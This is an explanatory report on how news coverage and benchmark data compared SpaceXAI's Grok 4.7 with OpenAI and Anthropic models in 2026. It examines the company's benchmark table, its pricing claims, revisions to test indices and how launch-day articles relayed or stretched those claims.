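# How the press judged Grok 4.7 against OpenAI and Anthropic

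## The launch of Grok 4.7 and the competition it entered

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and produce code. SpaceXAI, the artificial-intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 21 September 2026, mainly for programming and office work. Its chief rivals were the models of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Reviewers soon disagreed about how it compared. The news site Decrypt called it bigger but late to the frontier, the group of most capable models at the time, while other outlets focused on its low price and its coding. Much of that disagreement stems from the summer before the launch, when SpaceXAI came within two points of the lead on a widely quoted test before its rivals moved ahead again.

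### The company and its names

Musk founded the company as xAI. SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026. Teslarati, a site that follows Musk's businesses, reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The purchase put Grok, the social network X and the satellite internet service Starlink under one owner, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* noted. The combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

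Journalists have not settled on a name since. Martin Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, used SpaceXAI for the unit and SpaceX for its parent. The analyst firm Constellation Research wrote in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) that SpaceX itself had become SpaceXAI. A day after the launch, the news digest BriefTea still credited the model to "Elon Musk's xAI" in *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing*. The company's own account on the code-sharing site GitHub has the new name as its title and the old one in its handle. In coverage of Grok 4.7, all three names refer to the same developer.

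SpaceX also bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing code with AI, for $60 billion, exercising an option shortly after the stock market listing. In July Constellation Research expected the deal to close in the third quarter. Cursor and SpaceXAI had already trained one model together, Grok 4.5. The purchase gave Musk's company a ready audience of professional programmers, which helps explain why it sold its 2026 models more as tools for work than as chatbots. SpaceXAI's own data centres were a second unusual asset. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity that it was leasing to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

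### How developers pay for models and testers score them

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Developers who build on a model pay a token price, with one rate per million tokens the model reads (input) and a higher rate per million it writes (output). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for instance, costs $5 for input and $25 for output.

The cost of completing a task depends as much on how many tokens a model uses as on the price per token. In September, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost two and a half times as much per token, but on coding work it cost only about 15% more per task because it used a third of the tokens, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

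Users can shift that balance themselves by changing the reasoning effort, a setting with labels such as high, xhigh or max that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents it as a choice between more intelligence and faster, cheaper results. Artificial Analysis paid $0.82 per task for Astra at low effort and $3.26 at max. A score or cost therefore means little without the effort setting, and companies tend to publish their models' scores at the higher settings.

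A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, the figure journalists quoted most often when ranking models in the summer of 2026. In describing its method, Artificial Analysis calls the index a useful synthesis but acknowledges that it may not apply to every use.

Several of the newer benchmarks test agentic coding, in which the model plans a change to a program, edits the files, runs the code and checks the result. The model needs a harness, such as SpaceXAI's Grok Build, which is software that gives it tools and carries it through a long task. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. Simon Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI 3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, in a harness that OpenAI had built for it and 62.7% in the benchmark's default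 one. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

### Seven releases in three months

Grok 4.7 was SpaceXAI's third model since the start of July. OpenAI and Anthropic each brought out two important ones around the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | Token price per million, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (limited preview) | OpenAI | $5 / $30, by September $4 / $20 |
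| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $2 / $6 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5 / $25 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | $2 / $6 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $10 / $50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (limited release) | OpenAI | $10 / $50 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | $2 / $6 |

OpenAI opened GPT‑5.6 Sol only to a limited group on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), and Axios reported that the wide release would follow on 9 July. The 1 September date for Fable 5.1 is when Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced that all its customers could use the model.

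SpaceXAI began the summer well behind its competitors. Musk introduced Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus line, which had until recently been that company's best. SpaceXAI published a chart in which Grok 4.5 beat the then-current Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, at less than half the input price and about a quarter of the output price. Axios pointed out that SpaceXAI did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models. Some sceptics were still persuaded, including the developer Addy Osmani, who wrote in *Notes on Grok 4.5* that he had doubted earlier Grok launches but found Musk's description "directionally fair".

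The comparison was out of date after sixteen days, when Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on 24 July at the same token price. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) led with the control that lets users trade capability against cost, but the change in rank was more significant. Anthropic said that Opus 5 came close to its more expensive model, Fable 5, at half the price. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) reported that Opus 5 was at the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that day, ahead of Fable 5.

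Grok 4.6 closed most of that gap. On 12 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points on the Intelligence Index, five more than Grok 4.5 had scored a month before. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and was just behind Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62), all three at max effort. The firm wrote that the model brought SpaceXAI back to the frontier alongside OpenAI, with only Anthropic ahead.

The case for Grok 4.6 depended as much on its cost as on its score. SpaceXAI kept Grok 4.5's token price, which was more than 60% below those of Opus 5 and Sol, and Artificial Analysis measured the new model's cost at $0.84 per task. In the firm's test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 needed about half as many steps as Opus 5 and a quarter of the input tokens, though Opus 5 did the work better. The Chinese model Kimi K3 also cost $0.84 per task and scored only slightly lower than Grok 4.6.

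News coverage of Grok in August was warmer than usual. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* described a company that seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) placed both Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg back in the industry's "elite ranks". But it also cited John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who would not say that either had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The article added that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger, unreleased models.

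Belton and Artificial Analysis meant different things by "frontier," so they did not really contradict each other. Artificial Analysis applied the word to any model within a couple of points of the top of its index, and it could score only models on sale. An investor has reason to ask who is likely to lead next, so unreleased models matter. Reviews of Grok 4.7 again used the word in both senses, often without defining it.

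By then the top-ranked models had changed. Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra's first score was surprisingly low. In the passage that Willison quoted, Artificial Analysis gave it 61, no higher than Sol, five points below Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. By 9 September Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53, six points above Sol.

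It was mainly the test that changed in those six days. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index. The new version dropped a science quiz that the best models had nearly mastered, added long office projects and questions on thousands of pages of PDF documents, and gave more weight to private test sets, which developers cannot train their models to pass. Every score fell, and the ranking shifted in Astra's favour. Artificial Analysis released a further revision, version 4.3, soon after.

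Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, which can mislead anyone who compares an August article with a later one. The launch report gave the August model 61 points and a cost of $0.84 per task. Artificial Analysis' current page for the model, *Grok 4.6*, shows 31 points and $4.68 per task. The tasks became harder and longer, and nobody has suggested that the model became worse.

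Gaps between models within one version of the index are a safer guide, and they give a fairly clear picture of September. Fable 5.1 led Sol by five points on the old index and six on the new one, so its lead did not depend on the revision. Since Grok 4.6 had been level with Sol in August, SpaceXAI's best model had gone from two points behind the leader to about five in three weeks, without any change to the model. Astra's place is less certain because it rose to the top only under the new rules, though those rules also came closer to the long professional tasks for which SpaceXAI was preparing Grok 4.7.

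### What Musk promised

According to BriefTea, Musk had been talking about Grok 4.7 since late July, before Grok 4.6 was out. In the week Grok 4.6 launched, he said the next model should arrive in three to four weeks, and Axios quoted his prediction that it would "exceed all current models" after more training on SpaceX's own data. He was a little more careful in two posts on 15 August, which Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7* quotes. In one, he conceded that Fable 5 was "smarter overall" and recommended Grok 4.6 as much faster and cheaper. In the other, he gave Grok 4.7 "a good chance" of passing every current model in intelligence.

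At the start of September, Musk promised to release Grok 4.7 in ten days, or about 12 September, according to *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The model would have 2.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough gauge of its size. Musk expected it to run slightly slower than Grok 4.6 but beat it in every other respect.

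The Standard also recounted an August exchange between Musk and Cognition, a start-up that makes an AI programmer. Cognition had ranked Grok 4.6 above Sol and slightly below Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Musk replied that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models. He acknowledged that Anthropic might soon release better ones, but said he would be surprised if any model outdid Grok 4.7 at real-world engineering. This claim was narrower than a claim to general intelligence, so it could still hold if Anthropic released new models first, as it did.

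The date passed without a release. On 14 September Musk gave a much lower estimate of Grok 4.7, saying it was roughly as capable as Anthropic's Opus 5.0, not 5.1, and that its handling of images and other non-text material still needed repair. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his posts, with screenshots, in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Musk said that Grok 4.8 would be clearly better, that Grok 4.9 might reach the class of Astra and Fable, and that Grok 5 might pass everything then in existence. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, Musk replied that Grok 5 would be that system.

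New competition only partly explains why Musk lowered his forecast. Astra and Fable 5.1 were not yet on sale in August, when he predicted a model better than all current ones, so he could fairly say that the competition had since become stronger. But Opus 5 had been out since 24 July and led the Artificial Analysis index the week he made that prediction. A model that only matched Opus 5 in September therefore fell short of his forecast, even judged against the models available in August. Musk volunteered the lower estimate a week before the launch, so reporters who placed Grok 4.7 below Astra and Fable 5.1 were agreeing with him.

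Musk had said that Grok 4.7 would equal an Anthropic model, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) called it only "highly competitive in its class". The announcement described it as larger than its predecessor, with the same price and speed. The model appeared nine days after the date Musk had set and about two months after the Anthropic model.

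## What SpaceXAI's own figures showed

In its announcement, SpaceXAI called Grok 4.7 "highly competitive in its class" and supported this with a table of seven benchmarks, a few charts and the slogan "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models." Most of the first news reports took their facts from the announcement, so the company's choice of rivals, tests and settings shaped early coverage of the model.

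Grok 4.7 uses a new base model, larger than the one in Grok 4.6. A base model is the product of the first phase of training, and developers often reuse one across several releases, as Deutscher explained in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). A new one is therefore a bigger change than the version number suggests. SpaceXAI then trained the model for longer by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The tasks were harder this time, favouring problems that take many hours. The company said the resulting model checks its own work better and handles more material at once. Token prices did not change.

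### The seven benchmarks

SpaceXAI published the scores below. They are for Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort except where marked, Grok 4.6 at high, and the two rivals at max. The last column compares one model from each company, so it leaves out Grok 4.6.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | Grok 4.7's rank of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks from real work in Cursor | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 2nd |
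| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% (high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 2nd |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% | 1st |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects with thousands of source files | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 | 2nd |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long jobs on a computer's command line | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2nd |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Producing legal documents | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 1st |
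| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 3rd |

AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess in which a model gains points when judges prefer its work to another model's. According to Artificial Analysis, which built the test, the judges are three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None is from SpaceXAI, so any bias the judges have towards their own makers' models would work against Grok.

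Of the seven benchmarks, Grok 4.7 came first in electrical engineering and legal work, second on four others and last in clinical reasoning. Fable 5.1 came first on four and Sol on one. Grok 4.7's improvement over Grok 4.6 is clearer, because it scored higher on all seven. In the same three-way comparison, Grok 4.6 would have come first once, second twice and last four times.

On DeepSWE, only 2.7 points separate the three companies' models, so second place there means little. On AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.7 nearly matched the more expensive Fable 5.1, finishing 21 points behind it and 170 ahead of Sol. On the legal benchmark, Grok 4.7 scored almost three times as much as Fable 5.1, but still under 20%. In Artificial Analysis' own version of that benchmark, a judge passes a piece of work only if it meets every criterion, and one serious fabrication reduces the task's score to zero. Such strict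 marking would explain the low scores. Grok 4.6 was also well ahead of both rivals in legal work.

### The gap on Terminal-Bench

Among the percentage scores, Grok 4.7 trailed by the most on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 led by almost 20 points. On the 66 tasks that Artificial Analysis uses for the benchmark, a gap that size would be about 13 tasks. The deficit is awkward for SpaceXAI, which labelled this row "multi-hour terminal work" and had directed its training at long tasks. The training does seem to have helped, as Grok 4.6 scored only 20.3%.

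Grok 4.7's second place on this benchmark is uncertain. It beat Sol by 0.7 points, less than one task out of 66, and Artificial Analysis had measured Sol at 40% earlier in September, above SpaceXAI's score for Grok. Different test set-ups could easily produce a difference of that size.

A month earlier, in August, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, level with the leading models. For version 4.0, which is much harder, Terminal-Bench removed the tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five and repaired 19 others. A test cannot separate models well when most of them score close to 90%, so Grok probably looked level in August partly because the test was easy.

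SpaceXAI listed Fable 5.1 at 57.9% on this row, but Anthropic's launch table gave 55.8%, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 Review*, and OpenAI used the same figure as Anthropic. OpenAI reported 57.9% for a different model, GPT-6 Astra. SpaceXAI's figure may come from a copying mistake or a separate test run, or the match may be a coincidence. SpaceXAI's scores for Fable 5.1 were also higher than those OpenAI reported on DeepSWE (70.0% against 67.4%) and HealthBench Professional (62.1% against 58.1%). Any errors would have favoured Anthropic, and using the lower figures would not change Grok 4.7's rank on any of the three rows.

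### The missing OpenAI model

A more serious problem is that the table includes OpenAI's Sol but not Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing 18 days earlier. SpaceXAI's announcement did not explain the omission. Price is not a convincing reason, because Astra costs the same per token as Fable 5.1, which is in the table. SpaceXAI also had scores for Astra, which it included in charts further down the page. Its three percentages for Sol on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and HealthBench match to the decimal those in OpenAI's Astra announcement, which lists Astra's results in the next column.

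OpenAI's figures can fill part of the gap. They also cover Claude Opus 5, which Musk had named as Grok 4.7's rough equal a week before the launch. SpaceXAI left Opus 5 out of the table too, though it appears in the CursorBench chart.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 57.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.0% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
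| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 63.4% | 56.4% |

Astra is ahead on all three. It also beat Grok 4.7 on EEBench, as Deutscher pointed out in her launch report. If the table included Astra, Grok 4.7 would lose one of its two first places, drop from second to third on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and come last of four in clinical reasoning. The DeepSWE ranking is the least certain, because Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 68% on that benchmark, four points below Sol.

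On AA-Briefcase, however, Grok 4.7 would probably have outscored Astra. Artificial Analysis found Astra about 90 points above Sol on that test. Adding 90 to SpaceXAI's figure for Sol gives Astra roughly 1,577, 80 points below Grok 4.7, assuming the two companies' numbers are on the same scale. SpaceXAI published no Astra score for CursorBench or the legal benchmark. Leaving Astra out made Grok 4.7's ranks look better on about half the table.

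On three tests, Musk's forecast that Grok 4.7 would be "roughly as capable as Opus 5" was a little too favorable. Grok matched Opus 5 in clinical reasoning and was slightly behind in software engineering, but it was almost 15 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

### The chart that included Astra

SpaceXAI did compare Grok 4.7 with Astra on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI compiled from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis. The chart gives Elo ratings:

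| Model and effort | GDPval rating |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,735 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 1,695 |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 1,605 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1,542 |

On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5.1's 40-point lead over Grok 4.7 means judges would prefer Fable's work about 56% of the time. Grok 4.7's 153-point lead over Astra means they would prefer Grok's work about 71% of the time. Readers who saw only this chart could reasonably conclude that Grok had overtaken OpenAI's best model by a wide margin.

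But Astra does unusually badly on GDPval. In Artificial Analysis's own version of the test, Astra scored about 45 points below the older Sol, even though it beat Sol by six points on the firm's overall index. The firm also noticed that Astra took only 24 turns per task at max effort, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra may be stopping early on work where judges reward extra polish, though Artificial Analysis did not test that explanation.

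SpaceXAI compared Grok with Sol in the table, although Astra would mostly have been the harder opponent there, and with Astra on GDPval, where Sol would have been harder. The evidence is mixed on whether SpaceXAI chose the weaker opponents deliberately. It published at least one defeat, since the same group of charts shows Astra beating Grok on EEBench. Sol would also have lost to Grok on GDPval. If it scored 45 points above Astra in SpaceXAI's chart, it would have about 1,587, still below both Grok models.

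In August, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a rating of 1,753 on its own version of GDPval. The chart doesn't mean that the model had become worse since then, because an Elo rating depends on the opponents and on the model used to fix the scale, and Artificial Analysis has since revised the test.

### Effort settings and the ownership of CursorBench

The table could exaggerate Grok 4.7's progress, though probably not by much, because SpaceXAI ran it at xhigh effort but used Grok 4.6's scores at high. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Grok 4.6 a score of 44 on the Intelligence Index at both settings, although xhigh raised the cost per task from $1.86 to $2.32. An equal overall score could still hide differences on individual benchmarks. The DeepSWE comparison is cleaner because SpaceXAI used high effort for both models, and Grok 4.7 still scored 5.8 points higher.

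The mismatch does not affect how Grok 4.7 compares with its rivals. SpaceXAI reported Sol and Fable 5.1 at max effort, the top setting OpenAI offers for Sol, so the effort level is unlikely to have lowered their scores. But max effort also makes them expensive, which matters in the announcement's main chart because it plots CursorBench scores against average cost per task.

Under that chart, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.7 was "at the frontier in price-performance". Here "frontier" means that no other model in the chart scores higher for the same money or less, which is different from the sense that reviewers argued about. A cheap model of middling ability can meet that standard, and Grok 4.7 met it while scoring 5.5 points below Fable 5.1.

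CursorBench comes from Cursor, which SpaceX owns. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, says the benchmark's tasks are deliberately ambiguous, span several files and come from real Cursor sessions. Such tasks are closer to a programmer's ordinary work than short puzzles are. But Epoch AI takes its CursorBench scores from Cursor's public leaderboard, so they are not an independent check on Cursor's results.

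Common ownership could bias the test, because Cursor decides which tasks to include and how to mark them, and SpaceXAI may have access to similar data for training. SpaceXAI had already trained Grok 4.5 together with Cursor. A model can do better on work that resembles its training without either company cheating. Anthropic, a competitor, called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" in *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Fable 5, because Cursor supports every major model alongside its own. That argument is weaker when one of the competing developers owns Cursor.

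Fable 5.1 came first on CursorBench, so any bias toward Grok 4.7 was not large enough to put it on top. A smaller bias could still account for some of Grok's 4.6-point lead over Sol, and the cost chart depends on the same test. The other six benchmarks in the table do not come from Cursor, and on those Grok 4.7 had two first places, three seconds and a third.

### Half the price of what?

SpaceXAI did not say which models it considered "comparable". The token prices in its table make the claim look modest:

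| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Grok 4.7's price as a share, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $6 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4 | $20 | 50% / 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | $5 | $30 | 40% / 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | 40% / 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 20% / 12% |

"Half the price" is accurate for Sol's input tokens, but Grok 4.7 costs less than half as much in every other comparison in this table. At these rates, a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $3.20 with Grok 4.7, $8 with Sol and $20 with Fable 5.1.

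The two prices for Sol differ because OpenAI lowered its rates. Artificial Analysis correctly listed the model at $5 for input and $30 for output on 12 August. Nine days later, OpenAI cut the input price by 20% and the output price by a third. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described the new rates as promotional and guaranteed them only until 21 November. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* linked the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers. SpaceXAI used the reduced price in its table, although the old one would have made Grok look even cheaper by comparison.

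OpenAI also sells models that cost less than Grok. It had lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the family, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Luna is weaker, scoring 37 on the Intelligence Index against 44 for Grok 4.6 in the same comparison. SpaceXAI's slogan is therefore true only if "comparable" means about as capable as Grok or better, which is a fair reading.

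A stronger objection is that Grok loses its price advantage on cached text. Developers pay a much lower rate, known as the cached input price, when a model rereads text it has recently processed. This matters most for agents, which reread their instructions and earlier steps at every turn. SpaceXAI's price list has Grok 4.6 at $0.50 per million cached tokens, and the company said that Grok 4.7 would cost the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Sol's cached rate as $0.40. Anthropic charges $0.25 for Fable 5.1, according to claudefa.st, a site for users of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic had cut that rate from $1 and estimated that the change would lower the bill for heavily agentic work by up to about 45%.

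If Grok 4.7 has the same cached rate as Grok 4.6, a job in which an agent reads ten million tokens, nine million of them from the cache, and writes 100,000 would cost $7.10. The same job would cost $9.60 with Sol and $17.25 with Fable 5.1. Grok is still the cheapest, but it costs about three-quarters as much as Sol and 41% as much as Fable 5.1, rather than the 12% to 20% of Fable's cost that the main prices imply. The calculation leaves out any extra charges for storing text in the cache or for very long prompts. It also assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, and only measured costs per task can show how the models compare without that assumption.

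The "twice as fast" claim has less support. SpaceXAI said that Grok 4.7 ran at the same speed as Grok 4.6, which Artificial Analysis measured at 55 to 58 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists those two models at 66 and 69 tokens a second at max effort, so the standard Grok would be slightly slower than either. A slower model can still finish a task sooner by writing less, but SpaceXAI did not say whether it meant tokens per second or time per task.

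The company sells a fast version with twice the output speed at twice the price. At 110 to 116 tokens a second, it would be about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as Fable 5.1 for well under half the token price, which is close to what the slogan claims. The price claim fails against Sol, because the fast version costs $4 for input, the same as Sol, and $12 for output, 60% of Sol's rate.

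## News reports that relayed the announcement

Five technology sites published reports on Grok 4.7 within about eight hours of one another on launch day. They had little time to try the model, which SpaceXAI had trained for tasks lasting many hours, and most of their figures came from the company. The reports are good evidence of what SpaceXAI claimed, what it charged and where it sold the model, but weaker evidence of how Grok compared with its rivals. In a few places, their wording made Grok look cheaper or stronger than the company had claimed.

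### What the headlines stressed

Coding was the most common theme. Developer Tech, a site for programmers, was the first of the five to publish, and its report, *SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 targets coding at reduced token cost* (Daws, 2026), combined coding with price. The Apple news site iClarified left price out of its headline, *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.7 for Coding and Knowledge Work* (Levytam, 2026), and kept close to the announcement, which opens by calling Grok 4.7 the company's most powerful model "for coding and knowledge work". The trade site IT Brief used the same phrase in its headline, *xAI launches Grok 4.7 for coding & knowledge work* (Mitchell, 2026). A day later, Webrazzi published a Turkish report, *SpaceXAI, kodlama ve uzun süreli görevler için geliştirdiği Grok 4.7'yi tanıttı* (2026), whose headline describes a model for coding and long-running tasks.

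Franzen (2026) also began with coding gains and affordable pricing in VentureBeat's *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, but warned in the rest of the headline that high token consumption could wipe out the savings.

| Report | Date (local) | Headline's emphasis | Added in the summary or opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daws, Developer Tech | 21 September | Coding, lower token cost | Half the operating cost of rivals |
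| Levytam, iClarified | 21 September | Coding and knowledge work | CursorBench score, safeguards, token price |
| Franzen, VentureBeat | 21 September | Coding, unchanged price, high token use | Cost of a finished workload |
| Deutscher, SiliconANGLE | 21 September | Long tasks, safety | SpaceX's most capable model so far |
| Mitchell, IT Brief | 22 September | Coding and knowledge work | Harder coding jobs, safety checks |
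| Webrazzi | 22 September | Coding, long tasks | Self-checking, safeguards |
| BriefTea | 22 September | Musk's two months of teasing | Larger base model, unchanged price |

None of these headlines or opening lines mentions a competing model. Readers who stopped there would have learned what Grok 4.7 was for, and perhaps that it was cheap, but not which models SpaceXAI had compared it with.

### Several reports, one source

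The articles by Mitchell and Deutscher are the clearest examples of careful reporting on the announcement. Neither writer reported trying the model, and both clearly attributed the results to the company.

| | Mitchell, IT Brief | Deutscher, SiliconANGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals named | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Capability results | All seven benchmarks, with rivals' scores | Who led on two benchmarks, without scores |
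| Cost results | Token prices | Token prices and one cost per task |
| Source of the numbers | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| Writer's own test | None reported | None reported |
| SpaceX's ownership of Cursor | Not mentioned | Mentioned |

Both writers took the scores from the same source, so the agreement between their articles doesn't confirm that the scores are right. Counting web pages would exaggerate the support further, because IT Brief ran Mitchell's article on its Australian, New Zealand and British sites, and BriefTea then condensed the British copy into three sentences.

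BriefTea gave one score, a rise from 53% to 64% in electrical engineering, and said it came from the company's own testing. The summary line of Levytam's report gave Grok's 46.3% on CursorBench without a source or another model's score, so readers couldn't tell from that line how Grok compared. In SpaceXAI's table, Grok's score was above Sol's and below Fable 5.1's.

One source is enough for prices and availability, since SpaceXAI sets both. Mitchell gave the more useful account of availability, reporting that programmers could use Grok 4.7 in Cursor on desktop, web and iOS, from the command line, and through software development kits. They could also reach it through SpaceXAI's own API, third-party cloud platforms, and routers, which pass requests to a choice of models.

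Axios reported in July that customers in the European Union could not yet use Grok 4.5. Neither the announcement nor Mitchell nor Deutscher mentioned any regional limits on Grok 4.7, so European readers could not tell whether the same restriction applied.

Mitchell also reported that SpaceXAI had made the fast version, which costs twice as much per token, the default. The announcement did not mention this. The other reports led with the prices of $2 and $6, or said that the price had not changed, which was true only of the starting rate.

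The default affects the claim of "half the price". A job of a million input and 200,000 output tokens costs $3.20 on the standard version and $8 with Sol, but would cost $6.40 on the fast version, which is the default. A customer who kept the default would therefore pay 80% of Sol's price, though only about a third of Fable's. Mitchell did not specify whether the default applied everywhere or only in certain products, such as Cursor.

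For the higher price, the fast version generates text at twice the speed. Deutscher described it as processing prompts twice as fast, but prompt processing is a separate step that happens before the model generates text.

### From half the price to half the operating cost

In its slogan, SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.7 "at half the price of comparable models". The summary line of Daws's report changed this to "half the operating cost of rival systems", which is a considerably stronger claim.

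Operating cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses. On the sample job above, Sol's tokens cost two and a half times as much as the standard Grok's, so Grok would halve the bill only if it used no more than 1.25 times as many tokens as Sol. It could use just over three times as many tokens as Fable 5.1 and still halve the bill. The claim about operating cost could therefore be true for only one of the two rivals, or only for some kinds of work.

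SpaceXAI did publish some evidence on this point. The announcement includes a chart for one coding benchmark, CursorBench, with separate views for cost, tokens and steps. A writer could have used it to say something about the cost of that kind of programming, but it would not support the summary line's general statement about coding and professional work.

Daws also replaced "comparable models" with "rival systems", and that change alone makes the claim false. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna is a rival system and costs much less per token than Grok. The word "comparable" could be read to exclude weaker models like Luna.

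The summary line doesn't attribute the saving to SpaceXAI, either. It does describe Grok as "targeting" work at that cost, which a generous reader could take as a goal rather than a result. The headline's "reduced token cost" is also ambiguous. Grok's tokens were cheaper than those of its main rivals, but their price had not fallen since Grok 4.5 in July.

Franzen had the same prices as Daws and published about six hours later. He suggested that the unchanged price might be the most consequential part of the release for developers, then argued that the cost of completing a task could matter more. A reporter could therefore draw this distinction on launch day, although working out the cost per task required measurements that SpaceXAI's slogan did not include.

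Comparisons with "rivals" also soon became dated. By 24 September, iClarified had run headlines about a cheaper, faster Claude Opus 5.5 and about OpenAI halving its prices with new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Grok's price was still $2 and $6, but the "half" in the launch reports may no longer have applied to the models on sale that week.

### How many wins are "many"?

The Japanese technology site GIGAZINE reported that Grok 4.7 beat Sol and Fable on many scores. The claim is defensible, but it groups together two models that did very differently against Grok in SpaceXAI's table.

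| Opponent | Grok 4.7 scored higher | Grok 4.7 scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Both at once | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

"Many" is a fair description of Grok 4.7's wins over Sol but a generous one of its wins over Fable 5.1, which beat Grok more often than it lost. The sentence could also be read to mean that Grok beat both models on the same tests, which happened on only two, electrical engineering and legal work.

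Two of Grok's wins were by a point or less, one over Sol on Terminal-Bench and the other over Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE. Without them, Grok would have four wins against Sol and two against Fable. Sol beat Grok by only 1.7 points on DeepSWE, so the close results did not all favour Grok.

Counting wins also hides large differences. Grok was well ahead of Fable 5.1 in legal work and far behind it on Terminal-Bench. A law firm or a team that runs long jobs from the command line would care more about the gap in its own kind of work than about the total number of wins.

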